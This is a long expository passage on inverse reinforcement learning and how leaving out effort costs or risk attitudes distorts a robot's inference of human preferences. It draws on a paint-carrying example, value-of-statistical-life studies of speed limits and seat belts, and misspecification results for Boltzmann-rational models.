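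A second approach leaves the costs unchanged and distorts the probabilities. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) assume that a person has a set of probability distributions in mind and prepares for whichever has the highest expected cost. If the set contains only the true distribution, the person is risk-neutral, and if it contains every distribution, they prepare for the worst case. The learner starts with every distribution and uses each demonstration to rule some out. The model can also represent people who are cautious because they don't know the probabilities.

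In the basic version of the method, the learner knows the person's costs. If care takes an own-cost learner a lot of time and effort, the model would then fit the person's behaviour as that of someone who expects more spills than really happen. If care takes the learner little time and effort, the behaviour is harder to fit, because the person looks less cautious than neutral and the range Singh and colleagues describe runs only from neutral to worst-case. The learner could still fit it, but only by concluding that every distribution the person has in mind is too optimistic.

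Singh and colleagues also have a version for unknown costs, in which the designer lists features that might matter and the learner estimates a weight for each. Effort can be a feature, and the simulated example of the basic version already penalizes strong control actions. This version comes closest to what the paint carrier needs. It estimates products of probabilities and cost weights, then tries to separate them. In a simulation with three cost features, 200 demonstrations gave weights close to the true ones. But from 46 seconds of care by one person in one situation, the learner can infer only the ratio between the cost of a second and the weighted risk of a spill. It would need more varied evidence to separate the probabilities from the weights.

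In the method's main test, ten people in a driving simulator followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. With about a minute of data from each driver, the risk-sensitive model predicted their behaviour better than a risk-neutral one. That supports including risk attitude in the model, but it doesn't show that the model explains the behaviour correctly, because a driver who leaves a long gap may be afraid of a collision or may find constant braking tiring.

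In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) learn a distribution of possible rewards for each action, where most methods learn a single number, because the same action can have different results, for instance when a robot handles a fragile object. Their method looks for rewards under which the demonstrator is at least as likely as the learner to reach any given total reward. It doesn't estimate the demonstrator's risk attitude. They choose a risk attitude for each run, usually one that considers only the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, and leave learning it from demonstrations to future work.

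The risk attitude the learner assumes could greatly affect what it infers about paint spills. A 2 per cent risk of a spill makes up two-fifths of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, so a person who considers only those outcomes would count spills at twenty times their real probability. If the learner assumes this attitude but the person is risk-neutral, it will tend to underestimate how much they mind each spill. Wu and colleagues found that their results didn't depend much on the assumed attitude as long as it wasn't too far from the demonstrator's.

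One of the tests resembles hurrying with paint. A simulated running robot earned reward for its movement, but above a certain speed it had a 10 per cent chance of a large penalty, which represented a serious breakdown. After learning from ten recordings of a risk-averse expert, the new method scored 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for a method that copied the expert's actions. But the learner and the expert had the same simulated body, so c_R / c_H was one and the own-cost error could not arise. The learned reward can depend on the action and may therefore include effort, but it combines effort with damage, so a robot with a different body could not tell which part to keep.

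Some of this research uses the word "risk" differently. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), it means the chance that the robot has misunderstood the person and will perform badly, not how the person feels about spills.

### Where the formula stops working

The formula assumes that people can adjust their care smoothly. If they have only a few options, their choice shows only a range for the weight they put on harm. In Shavell's example, a person who chooses moderate care over none must put the harm above 60, because care that costs 3 removes five percentage points of risk. Not choosing high care shows that they put it below 150. A learner that uses its own cost of care, a tenth of the person's, would infer a range of 6 to 15. The two ranges don't overlap, so the learner is wrong even if it infers a range instead of a single value.

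The learner may also be wrong about k, the rate at which care reduces the risk. Suppose it has the right cost of care but thinks k is 0.1 when it is really 0.05. If it works from the 2 per cent spill rate, it infers a harm weight of $5, half the true value. If it works from the 46 seconds and the starting risk, it infers $50, five times the true value, because it thinks the person has made the trip far safer than they have. A learner with both kinds of evidence could notice that something is wrong, since by its own model 46 seconds should leave a risk of only 0.2 per cent, not 2 per cent.

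A robot can make this mistake even if its seconds cost the same as the person's. If slowing down steadies the tin twice as well in the robot's grip as in a human hand, and the robot assumes that people get the same benefit, it will infer $5 from the spill rate. The inference depends on c/k, the cost of reducing the risk by a given proportion, which is determined by both the cost of a second and how much a second of care reduces the risk.

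The cost of a second may also rise as the arm tires. If it does, the formula should use the cost of the last second the person was willing to spend. A learner that uses the average cost over the whole crossing will underestimate the harm weight.

A learner can also go wrong when the person misjudges the risks. Someone who believes every risk is half its real size will stop after 32 seconds, thinking the risk is 2 per cent when it is really 4. A learner that assumes they know the real risks will infer $5 when the true figure is $10. The textbook chapter *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability* notes that people also make the opposite mistake, and may take far too much precaution when they overestimate the probability of an accident.

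The person carrying the paint is often not the one who minds the stain, as when a hired decorator works on someone else's carpet. In Shavell's model, people take no care if they don't have to pay for the harm they do, and the best amount of care if they must pay for all of it. If the decorator expects to pay for half the damage from a $10 stain, a learner that knows the decorator's costs of care exactly will still infer a harm weight of $5, which reflects the decorator's preferences rather than the carpet owner's.

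Under a negligence rule, the decorator pays only if they were less careful than the law requires, so they have reason to meet that standard but not to exceed it. Shavell adds that courts usually leave out kinds of care that are difficult to check, such as how often a driver looks in the mirror. The decorator might therefore walk slowly enough to meet the standard but give little attention to the paint, and a robot that learned from the footage would detect only the pace.

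Other people's care can also mislead the learner. Feldman and Kim describe an accident that would cost $1,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of happening. One party could prevent it entirely for $60, and the other could halve the risk for $40. Once the second has paid, the first would be spending $60 to avoid an expected loss of $50, so it makes sense for the first to do nothing. An observer who didn't know about the second party's precaution would conclude that the accident would cost less than $600. A robot could make the same mistake about a decorator who walks briskly because the owner has already moved the furniture out of the way.

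## Seat belts, helmets and speed limits: the same inference in economics

Since at least the 1970s, economists have used the care people take to infer how much they mind harm, mostly death rather than damage such as stained carpets. They observe whether people take a precaution, estimate the time, money and discomfort it requires, and calculate how much those people must value the added safety. Governments use the results to decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth the money.

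Economists usually express the result as the value of a statistical life. Suppose a device lowers each user's risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, and people will put up with costs of up to $50 a year to use it. Among 100,000 users, the device prevents one death on average and the users together give up $5 million, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. Nobody has offered that sum for any particular person. The calculation is

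value of a statistical life = cost of the precaution / reduction in the risk of death

This is the harm weight of a death, measured in money, and it comes from the same rule that gave the paint carrier's 46 seconds of extra care. As in Shavell's example, a choice between a few options gives only an upper or lower limit: someone who uses the device when it costs $50 must value a statistical life at $5 million or more, and someone who refuses it must value one at $5 million or less.

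### What American states accepted for faster roads

In 1974, Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 on rural interstate highways, and forty of them immediately did. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, estimated that speeds in these states rose by about 4 per cent, or 2.5 miles per hour, and fatality rates by roughly 35 per cent. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death.

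To put a price on those hours, the two economists used the average wage in the states concerned, which their companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), gives as $12.33 in 1997 dollars:

125,000 hours × $12.33 per hour = $1.54 million per death

The result has a sampling error of about a third, and it is also proportional to the assumed value of an hour. The same data give $0.92 million if an hour is worth 60 per cent of the wage, as seat-belt researchers often assume, and $3.08 million if it is worth twice the wage. The companion paper divides vehicle miles by average speed, so two people in one car count once. Counting an average of 1.5 people per vehicle, with an hour valued at the wage, would give $2.3 million.

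Ashenfelter and Greenstone call $1.54 million an upper bound because a state would raise the limit only if it valued the time saved more than the lives lost. A state that valued a life at $1 million would have raised the limit, and so would one that valued a life at $100,000. Their 2002 working paper also tried to estimate the value states placed on a life from which states raised the limit and which didn't. The estimates were mostly below $1.54 million but very imprecise. The upper bound also depends on the value placed on time. If voters valued an hour at twice the wage, a state that valued a life at $2.5 million would have raised the limit too.

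The inference also assumes that legislators knew the likely effects and chose as a typical driver would have. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find both assumptions plausible. In 1984, the National Research Council had published a widely circulated report on the effects of speed limits, and no state later reversed its decision.

In Ashenfelter and Greenstone's raw data, speeds and deaths were almost uncorrelated, because people slow down when a road is dangerous, for instance in bad weather. Using those data directly would have put the value of the time saved per death at about $40,000, or in another version slightly below zero. To find the real effect, Ashenfelter and Greenstone had to look only at the changes in speed that the new limit had caused. The same problem matters for any learner that relies on recordings of ordinary behaviour. If people walk slowly mainly when the tin is very full,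 a robot that compares slow crossings of the carpet with fast ones could conclude that slowing down does little good.

Separate estimates for the 21 states with complete data ranged from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, although chance could account for the whole spread. The weighted average was $1.14 million. Only three of the estimates were statistically significant on their own, and these averaged $2.31 million. If journals had published only those three, readers would have seen an average about twice that of the full set.

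### The price of wearing a seat belt

A seat belt that is already in the car costs its user only a few seconds and some discomfort. In 1979, the economist Glenn Blomquist worked out how to derive the value of a statistical life from these costs, and later studies have used his framework. Andersson (2012), in *Consistency in preferences for road safety*, applied it to a Swedish postal survey from 1998. In simplified form, the calculation is

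value of a statistical life = (time cost + discomfort cost + adjustment for usage) / reduction in risk

The reduction in risk covers injuries as well as deaths, with each injury counted as a fraction of a death. The adjustment is positive if most people use the device and negative if most don't, because a device that most people use is evidently worth more to the typical person than it costs.

About 82 per cent of the respondents said they always wore a belt in the back seat. Andersson assumed that fastening it took 1.67 hours a year and valued an hour at 60 per cent of the average wage after tax, which makes the time worth about 56 kronor ($9) a year. He put the cost of discomfort at 2,128 kronor ($350), based on Blomquist and later American research. The adjustment for usage adds about 230 kronor. Together with an assumed risk reduction of 11.6 in 100,000, these figures give a value of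 a statistical life of 21 million kronor ($3.4 million).

Discomfort makes up almost nine-tenths of the total cost in this calculation, and fastening time about 2 per cent. If the people in the survey behaved the same way but found the discomfort half as bad as Andersson assumed, the value of a statistical life would fall to about $1.9 million. If they found it twice as bad, the value would rise to about $6.4 million.

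In *Automobile Seatbelt Usage and the Value of Statistical Life* (2007), Viscusi and Hakes applied Blomquist's framework to American data and estimated the value of a statistical life at $1.9 million to $8.4 million. An earlier version, Hakes and Viscusi's *The Rationality of Automobile Seatbelt Usage* (2004), gave $2.2 million to $7.9 million. The top of the 2007 range is more than four times the bottom. If Andersson's other figures are held fixed, varying discomfort from half his estimate to twice it would alone produce a range whose top is more than three times its bottom.

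### Helmets and belts in the same survey

Andersson repeated the calculation for bicycle helmets, which only 10 per cent of respondents always wore. The value of a statistical life came to 147 million kronor ($24 million), seven times the figure from seat belts.

The helmet implies a higher value than the seat belt, even though fewer people use it, because Andersson assumed the same time and discomfort for both devices but estimated a risk reduction about nine times smaller for the helmet. Dividing the same cost by a risk reduction nine times smaller gives a value nine times higher. The adjustment for usage then raises the belt figure by 11 per cent and lowers the helmet figure by 16 per cent, which leaves a ratio of seven. In the survey, eight times as many people always wore belts as always wore helmets, but this difference hardly affects the result.

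The most likely explanation is therefore that the assumed costs are wrong. Andersson doubts that the gap reflects a real difference in preferences, and he trusts the belt figure more because the estimates of time and discomfort came from seat belts. If a helmet's discomfort cost were about 550 kronor a year instead of 2,128, the two values would match. Most people would still not wear a helmet, because it would cost them about 610 kronor a year in time and discomfort and provide safety worth only about 260 kronor. But nobody measured how much helmets bothered the respondents. If helmets are more of a nuisance than belts, the true gap is wider than sevenfold.

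Both figures come from the same survey, and 71 of the 73 respondents who always wore a helmet also always wore a rear belt, so differences between belt wearers and helmet wearers can't explain much of the gap. The law doesn't explain it either. Sweden required rear belts but not helmets, and Andersson left the fine for not wearing a belt out of his calculation because he expected its effect to be negligible. Including it would lower the value inferred from belts and widen the gap, since some people would be wearing belts to avoid the fine.

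Misperceived risk is harder to rule out. Andersson found no significant link between precautions and how dangerous people thought the roads were. Those who always wore a helmet put their yearly risk of dying in traffic at about 3.3 in 100,000, and those who never wore one at about 3.4. But the question was about all traffic deaths, not how much a helmet would help. If people believed a helmet protected as well as a seat belt, the calculation would give about $2.6 million, slightly less than the value from belts.

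Estimates in this field often differ widely. Andersson cites a 2011 review in which estimates from road safety ranged from $150,000 to $36 million. Some of that variation is expected, because people in richer countries can afford to pay more for safety, but some comes from the methods.

### Whether people weigh such small risks at all

These calculations assume that people compare the cost of a precaution with its benefit. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, doubted that they do. At the time, few American motorists wore belts. The three psychologists estimated that about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, so nearly every trip without a belt saved a little effort and had no bad consequences. People have limited time, energy and attention, and someone who worried about every remote danger would get nothing else done.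 Most of us ignore the possibility that a lift will fall or a dam will burst, and Slovic and colleagues thought that many motorists treated car accidents in the same way. (Later models treat attention formally as a cost.)

If that is right, an unfastened belt may reveal very little about how much someone values their life. Suppose a belt halves the risk of death, and fastening it takes 1.67 hours a year over the 800 car trips that Slovic and colleagues give as the American average. That is seven and a half seconds a trip, worth about 2.6 cents at $12.33 an hour. An observer who counted only this time would conclude that a person who left the belt off valued a statistical life at less than $180,000, but that person might never have thought about it.

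An insurance experiment supports the psychologists' view. Players in a farm management game could insure against five hazards, each with an expected loss of $495 and a premium of $500. Seventy-three per cent insured against a 1-in-4 chance of losing $1,980, but only 33 per cent insured against a 1-in-500 chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm. A learner that multiplied probability by loss would infer that most players minded losing the farm less, dollar for dollar, than losing $1,980.

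Slovic and colleagues also gave 79 people, mostly students, figures on the risk of driving. One group read the probabilities of death and injury for a single trip, and the other read them for 40,000 trips, or roughly fifty years of driving. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1 per cent and the chance of a disabling injury is about 33 per cent. The risk per trip was the same for both groups, but 39 per cent of the lifetime group expected to wear seat belts more often, while only about 10 per cent of the single-trip group (4 of 41) expected any change. The time frame may not account for the whole difference, because the single-trip group also read that belts were unnecessary and the lifetime group that they were important. The participants also only predicted what they would do.

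Viscusi and Hakes, however, found patterns that would be surprising if people ignored the risk altogether. In their survey of 465 adults, belt use was more likely among people who said they would pay more for safety, people who didn't smoke, and people whose beliefs about risks closely followed the real risks. The values implied by seat-belt use did not differ statistically from the values people stated. Viscusi and Hakes conclude that consumers consistently balance the expected safety benefits of a belt against the time and discomfort of wearing it.

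Andersson found no such link in Sweden. Among people who said they would pay nothing to reduce their risk, 80 per cent wore rear belts, compared with 81 per cent of those whose answers implied that they valued safety most. The problem may be the survey answers rather than the decisions about belts. Andersson estimated that people would pay only about 13 per cent more for a safety device that reduced their risk by twice as much, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would give up for safety.

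Even the American results only partly support the method. If people wear belts more often when the benefit is larger or the cost is smaller, they are responding to both, but the economists could still have the wrong figure for either. If an analyst overstated every cost fourfold, the inferred value of a life would also be about four times too high, yet the model would still correctly predict who wears a belt. An own-cost learner has the same problem with paint.

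The sevenfold gap between belts and helmets is a ratio between two estimates whose true values are unknown, so it doesn't measure how wrong such a learner would be. The economists also tried to estimate what the precaution cost the people who took it, which an own-cost learner doesn't attempt. A machine that spent the same time on the belt but felt no discomfort would infer from the Swedish figures that a statistical life is worth about $0.4 million, instead of $3.4 million.

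## Boltzmann-rational models and the missing effort term

The seat-belt calculations treat a person's choice as consistent: they wear the belt or they don't. People who carry paint vary more, and the same person may cross the carpet slowly on one trip and quickly on the next. Many IRL methods allow for this with a Boltzmann-rational model, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes a worse one. Each option has the probability

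P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

The rationality parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If β is zero, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best option approaches 100 per cent. For a choice between two options, the formula becomes

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β × (reward of A − reward of B)

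If rewards are in dollars, β is measured per dollar. At β = 10 per dollar, an advantage of ten cents makes the better option 2.7 times as likely as the other, and fifty cents makes it 148 times as likely.

The name comes from physics, where the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the choice model to the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 work. Luce assumed that the relative odds of choosing between two options don't depend on what else is available, which leads to a formula of this kind. Brian Ziebart and colleagues later derived it in IRL using maximum entropy. Many patterns of behaviour could produce the averages in a set of demonstrations, such as the average spill rate and the average time per trip. Ziebart's method picks the most random of these patterns to avoid assuming anything the demonstrations don't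 support, and the result has the same exponential form.

The Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models are the same for a single choice but can differ in tasks with several steps. The Boltzmann-rational model scores each action as if the person will choose perfectly from then on, while the maximum-entropy model accounts for randomness in the person's later choices.

### Quick or careful

Suppose a person has only two ways to carry the tin. Quick carrying spills paint on 6 per cent of trips and careful carrying on 1 per cent. A spill has a harm weight of $10, the person counts the extra effort of careful carrying as a $0.40 loss, and β is 10 per dollar. Care prevents 0.05 × $10 = $0.50 of expected damage, which exceeds the effort by $0.10. Multiplying this difference by β gives 1, so the person is careful on 73 per cent of trips.

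A cost-blind learner that knows β can infer the $0.10 advantage from the 73 per cent. But its model accounts only for spilled paint, so it concludes that 0.05 × L = $0.10 and that a spill is as bad as losing $2.

Now suppose the tin is heavier and the extra effort costs $0.60. Care is now $0.10 worse than carrying the tin quickly, and the person is careful on only 27 per cent of trips. The same learner infers a harm weight of −$2, which would mean the person likes spills. A robot that adopted this figure would carry the tin quickly even if care took no extra time or effort, and it would tip the paint out on purpose if it had that option.

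An own-cost learner, which assumes that care costs the person the same as it costs the robot, does slightly better. If that cost is $0.04, the learner infers $2.80 in the first case and −$1.20 in the second.

| Effort cost the learner assumes | Inferred L when effort really costs $0.40 | Inferred L when effort really costs $0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| The true cost | $10 | $10 |
| The robot's cost, $0.04 | $2.80 | −$1.20 |
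| None | $2 | −$2 |

All of these figures follow from

inferred L = true L − (true effort cost − assumed effort cost) / reduction in risk

In the first case, the cost-blind learner underestimates the harm weight by $0.40 / 0.05 = $8, which leaves an estimate of $2. The economists' formula for the value of a statistical life gives the same $8, which is the harm weight at which care is exactly worth the effort.

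The error is larger when the damage is rarer. When care reduces the risk by five percentage points, each cent of effort that the learner leaves out lowers the inferred harm weight by 20 cents. If care reduced the chance of breaking a vase by only half a percentage point, each omitted cent would lower it by $2. After a hundred trips, the learner that ignores effort would estimate $2 with a standard error of about 45 cents. More trips would shrink the standard error but leave the estimate wrong.

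Lowering β brings the choice between careful and quick carrying closer to even odds, but it can't make quick carrying the more frequent choice for someone who minds spills. In a cost-blind model with these two options, anyone who minds spills at all is careful on at least half of their trips, however low β is. If the model includes an effort cost, quick carrying can be the better choice, and it is then also the more frequent one.

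Explaining the quick trips by noise or by effort also leads to opposite predictions about how the spill rate would change if the person chose more reliably. The person with the heavy tin spills on about 4.7 per cent of trips. If they always chose what was best for them, they would carry the tin quickly every time and spill on 6 per cent. A learner that treated their quick trips as mistakes would expect the spill rate to fall to 1 per cent.

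### When beta absorbs the effort

A designer might rule out negative harm weights, since few people want paint on their carpet, and let the learner estimate β as well. With a positive harm weight and positive β, a model without an effort term always predicts care on more than 50 per cent of trips. The person carries the heavy tin carefully on only 27 per cent, so the estimate of β falls towards zero, which brings the prediction as close as possible. The model then treats the person's choices as random, even though they had a good reason to carry the tin quickly on most trips.

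The same thing happens less visibly with the lighter tin. If the learner is given the $10 cost of a spill, it calculates that taking care is better by $0.50. It has to lower β from 10 to 2 to explain why the person is careful on only 73 per cent of trips. The person seems five times less reliable than they are because the model leaves out the effort they weighed.

If the learner estimates both β and the rewards, it can't determine either separately, because the formula contains only their product. A person with a harm weight of $10, an effort cost of $0.40 and a β of 10 behaves the same way as one with a harm weight of $100, an effort cost of $4 and a β of 1. Observing more choices won't distinguish them, because they would also behave identically with any other tin or carpet.

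This makes the own-cost learner's error worse. With β fixed at its true value, it inferred a harm weight of $2.80 from the lighter tin, but that estimate fits only that tin. If a fuller tin spilled on 12 per cent of quick trips and 2 per cent of careful ones, with the same effort, the person would be careful on 99.8 per cent of trips, while the learner would predict 92 per cent. If the learner can also adjust β, it can fit both tins perfectly with an effort cost of $0.04, a β of 100 and a harm weight of $1. Its predictions improve, but its harm weight is now further from the true value, with the same tenfold error as in the example with 46 seconds of care.

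In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use a low β as a warning that the robot's model lacks something the person cares about. They scale every set of reward weights to the same overall size so that values of β are comparable. The robot then estimates β and the weights together. If β is low for every set of weights, the robot can stop and ask the person, or ignore the demonstration and keep its earlier beliefs.

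In a test of this idea, twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included the speed of the movement and the cup's distance from the table and from the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred this correctly, with a high β, from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When people instead tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, which the model didn't include, β was low for every set of weights, as intended.

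The warning failed when the person started in a different position. Some movements that kept the cup away from the person now also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from these movements that the person cared about the laptop.

The same failure is likely with effort and spills. Carrying paint quickly saves effort but spills more, so a learner that models spills but not effort can fit the behaviour quite well by assuming that the person minds spills only a little, or likes them. β drops sharply only if the designer has ruled out that assumption.

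Even when the warning works, the robot can't learn from it what its model is missing. In a second study by Bobu and colleagues, another twelve people pushed the arm to correct its movements. In some tasks, they corrected the cup's tilt, which the robot's model didn't include. A standard method with a fixed β then changed the robot's distance from the table, which nobody had asked for. Estimating β reduced these unwanted changes significantly and made no detectable difference in tasks where the model was adequate. But the robot still didn't learn to hold the cup upright. A paint-carrying robot using this method would similarly keep whatever harm weight it started with.

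### Adding effort to the formula

The obvious remedy is to subtract the effort cost from the reward:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × (reward − effort cost))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Solving for the harm weight gives

L = (effort cost + ln(P(careful) / P(quick)) / β) / reduction in risk

This is ($0.40 + $0.10) / 0.05 = $10 with the lighter tin and ($0.60 − $0.10) / 0.05 = $10 with the heavier one. The learner now infers the same preference whether the person takes care 73 per cent of the time or 27 per cent.

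To use this formula, the learner needs the person's effort cost in the same units as the harm. It also needs the options the person thought they had, how much they believed care would reduce the risk, and β. In the lighter-tin example, errors in β change the estimate least. A learner that assumed a β of 5 would infer $12, and one that assumed 20 would infer $9. One that overestimated the effort cost by half would infer $14, and one that assumed care reduced the risk by ten points instead of five would infer $5. Unless the learner can compare several tasks, it needs to get these figures from a source other than the person's choices.

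Some robotics models already contain an effort term, but their designers put it there for other purposes. In their model of corrections, Bobu and colleagues assume that people want the robot to move well but also want to push it as little as possible. The robot compares the push it felt with the gentlest push that would have had the same effect:

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest one, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight of effort. Wasted effort lowers β, because someone who pushes inefficiently is probably trying to change something the robot doesn't know about. The designers choose λ in advance, and if they set it to twice the correct value, every estimate of β is half what it should be.

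Their model of demonstrations has no effort term. It assumes that a person who guides the arm through a whole movement cares mainly about where the arm goes, not about the actions needed to get it there. That assumption may be reasonable for a short demonstration in a laboratory, where people know that the robot is learning from them. It is less plausible for someone who carries paint all day and isn't trying to teach anyone.

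*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) applies the Boltzmann formula twice, once to the person's choice of plan and once to how they carry it out. The cost of carrying out a plan may include path length, control effort and task-specific risks. People in this model also tend to choose plans with a low execution cost, so someone could prefer a short route across the carpet because it is less tiring. According to the paper, the terms in the cost determine which departures from ideal behaviour the model predicts. If a designer includes effort but uses the robot's cost for it instead of the person's, the learner will make the own-cost error in both the plan and the movement.

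### Which modelling errors are harmless

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so researchers have tried to work out which mistakes matter. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) uses two tests for an inferred reward. The reward passes the weaker test if it has the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter test if it ranks all possible policies in the same order.

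A learner with a Boltzmann-rational model passes the weaker test if, in every situation, the person takes each action at least some of the time and takes the truly best one most often. It passes the stricter test only if the person is exactly Boltzmann-rational, though its value for β may be wrong. A learner that assumes the person chooses perfectly fails both tests if its model is wrong in any way.

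Another result in the same paper applies directly to a missing effort term. If a person behaves exactly as the model predicts, but for an altered version of the true reward, the learner will infer the altered reward. The mistake is then harmless only if the alteration doesn't affect what the test compares. In the paint example, the true reward is the dislike of spills that the robot should adopt, and the alteration subtracts effort from it.

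With an effort cost of $0.40, careful carrying is still the best option if a spill is worse than losing $8, but quick carrying is best if a spill is less bad than that. The person with a harm weight of $10 therefore passes. But Skalse and Abate's guarantee has to hold for every possible reward, including those with harm weights below $8, so by that standard a learner can't safely leave effort out.

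The learner could instead infer a reward that depends on the person's actions as well as the paint. Its model would then be correct, but the inferred reward would include the person's effort, so it couldn't simply be given to a robot. Skalse and Abate show that even when a learner's model is correct, the reward it infers isn't guaranteed to lead to the right behaviour once actions have different effects. A robot arm changes both the effects of the actions and the effort they take.

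These tests don't distinguish small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if both rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it ignores differences in scale. For a learner with a Boltzmann-rational model, the error stays within a given limit only if the alteration moves every possible reward by no more than that limit. The tolerable alteration grows in proportion to the size of the reward, so leaving out $0.40 of effort matters much less if a spill would ruin a valuable carpet than if it would ruin an old one.

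With only two options, this distance can only be 0 or 1, unless the person is indifferent. By this measure, the learner that inferred $2 instead of $10 has made no error, and the one that inferred −$2 has made the largest possible error. This measure is sensible if the robot only has to choose between quick and careful carrying. It understates the first learner's error if the robot will later weigh spills against things with known prices, such as a lid or a scratched door frame.

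Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann-rational one, guarantees a small error in the inferred reward when the error in predicted behaviour is small. In the paint example, if care is effortless, a person who minds a spill as much as losing one cent is careful on 50.1 per cent of trips, and a person who likes a spill as much as gaining one cent is careful on 49.9 per cent. Two people with opposite preferences therefore behave almost identically. A learner that leaves out effort can be unable to tell these preferences apart even when the person minds spills a great deal. With a harm weight of $10 and an effort cost of $0.50, the person is careful half the time, and chance decides whether the learner infers that they like spills.

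In an earlier plain-language summary, Skalse and Abate called the Boltzmann-rational model robust to at least moderate errors. The 2024 paper concludes that IRL is highly sensitive to even very mild ones. Both conclusions can be right, because the first relies on the weaker test, which covers only the best policies.

The papers' shared conclusion that a wrong β is harmless holds only when the learner infers the whole reward, because the error then rescales every part of the reward equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. When part of the reward has a fixed dollar value, such as $0.40 of effort, a wrong β changes the estimate of harm relative to that part. This is why the estimates of $12 and $9 differed from the true $10.

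### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they begin with a negative result for tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the demonstrations. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

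Their main result gives an upper limit on the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

The divergence measures how differently the model and the person distribute probability among the actions. The number c describes how sharply behaviour responds to changes in the reward, and it must be positive over the whole range of rewards the learner considers. Roughly, this means that once raising the reward for something starts to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again.

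The theorem covers a missing effort term because it doesn't depend on why the model is wrong, but its guarantee is weak in the paint example. Suppose the learner considers harm weights from zero to $10. A model that ignores effort predicts that someone with a harm weight of $10 will be careful on 99 per cent of trips. Near that weight, predicted behaviour barely changes with the harm weight, so c is tiny. With the lighter tin, the actual error is $8, but the theorem guarantees only that the typical error is at most about $30, three times the width of the range.

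Hong and colleagues also work out the limit for people who misjudge the effects of their actions and for people who care too little about the future. They don't do so for effort. In simulations of both biases, the error in the reward shrank as the model came closer to the person's real behaviour.

The researchers found the same pattern with data from people. They trained a program to imitate ten participants steering a simulated lunar lander. The learner had to infer the landing pad's position from the program's behaviour. The learner started with a model of a near-perfect pilot, which the researchers gradually replaced with the imitation program itself. The closer the model came to the imitation program, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

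That is encouraging, but the participants were trying to reach the pad and mostly failed because they misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Steering the lander well presumably took little more effort than steering it badly, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people choose to accept a worse result.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving it unclear when the condition on c holds, and for assuming that only one reward fits the data best. They also object to measuring error as the numerical difference between rewards. By that measure, harm weights of one cent and minus one cent are almost the same, although they would lead a robot to do opposite things. But the numerical difference does distinguish a weight of $2 from one of $10, and Skalse and Abate's measure doesn't. A robot that has to decide both whether to avoid spills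 and how much to spend on avoiding them needs low error on both measures.

### Letting beta vary

People choose more reliably in some situations than in others, and a single β can't represent this. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single β with a function β(s), whose value can differ for each state s. For example, a person might choose less reliably while stepping over a cable than while walking on an open floor.

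This makes it even harder to separate reliability from reward when observing only one person. The person's choices now determine only β(s) multiplied by the reward in each state, so low reliability near the good carpet looks the same as a weak interest in keeping it clean. Lerner proposes observing several people who share the same reward but are unreliable in different places. In a small grid world, this method seemed to recover the parameters of simulated agents that followed the model exactly. Lerner also planned to test it on recordings of 88 people playing a cooking game but didn't complete those tests.

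Even if the method worked as intended, it wouldn't replace an effort term. With any positive β(s), careful carrying is still at least as likely as quick carrying for someone who minds spills, so the method can't explain the person with the heavy tin. Comparing several people doesn't solve this either, because if careful carrying tires everyone, the learner will find the same reluctance in everyone and attribute it to the reward they share.

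*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers β for some of people's comparisons of language model answers. It does this when a cognitive bias has probably distorted a comparison, so that the comparison has less influence on the inferred reward. A similar method could give less weight to paint-carrying trips on which the person was tired. This would help if the learner also had plenty of trips on which care was easy. If it had only the trips with the heavy tin, lowering β would make the error worse. A cost-blind learner that assumed a β of 5 instead of 10 would infer a harm weight of −$4 instead of −$2.

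Letting β vary by state can also affect what a robot tries to do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a robot that aims to preserve people's ability to reach their goals. If its model of a person has a state-dependent β, the robot has an incentive to bring about states in which β is high. This could be useful if it leads the robot to clear the cable off the floor. But if the model represents the effort of carrying a heavy tin as poor judgement, the robot might try to help the person concentrate when they would rather have help with the weight.

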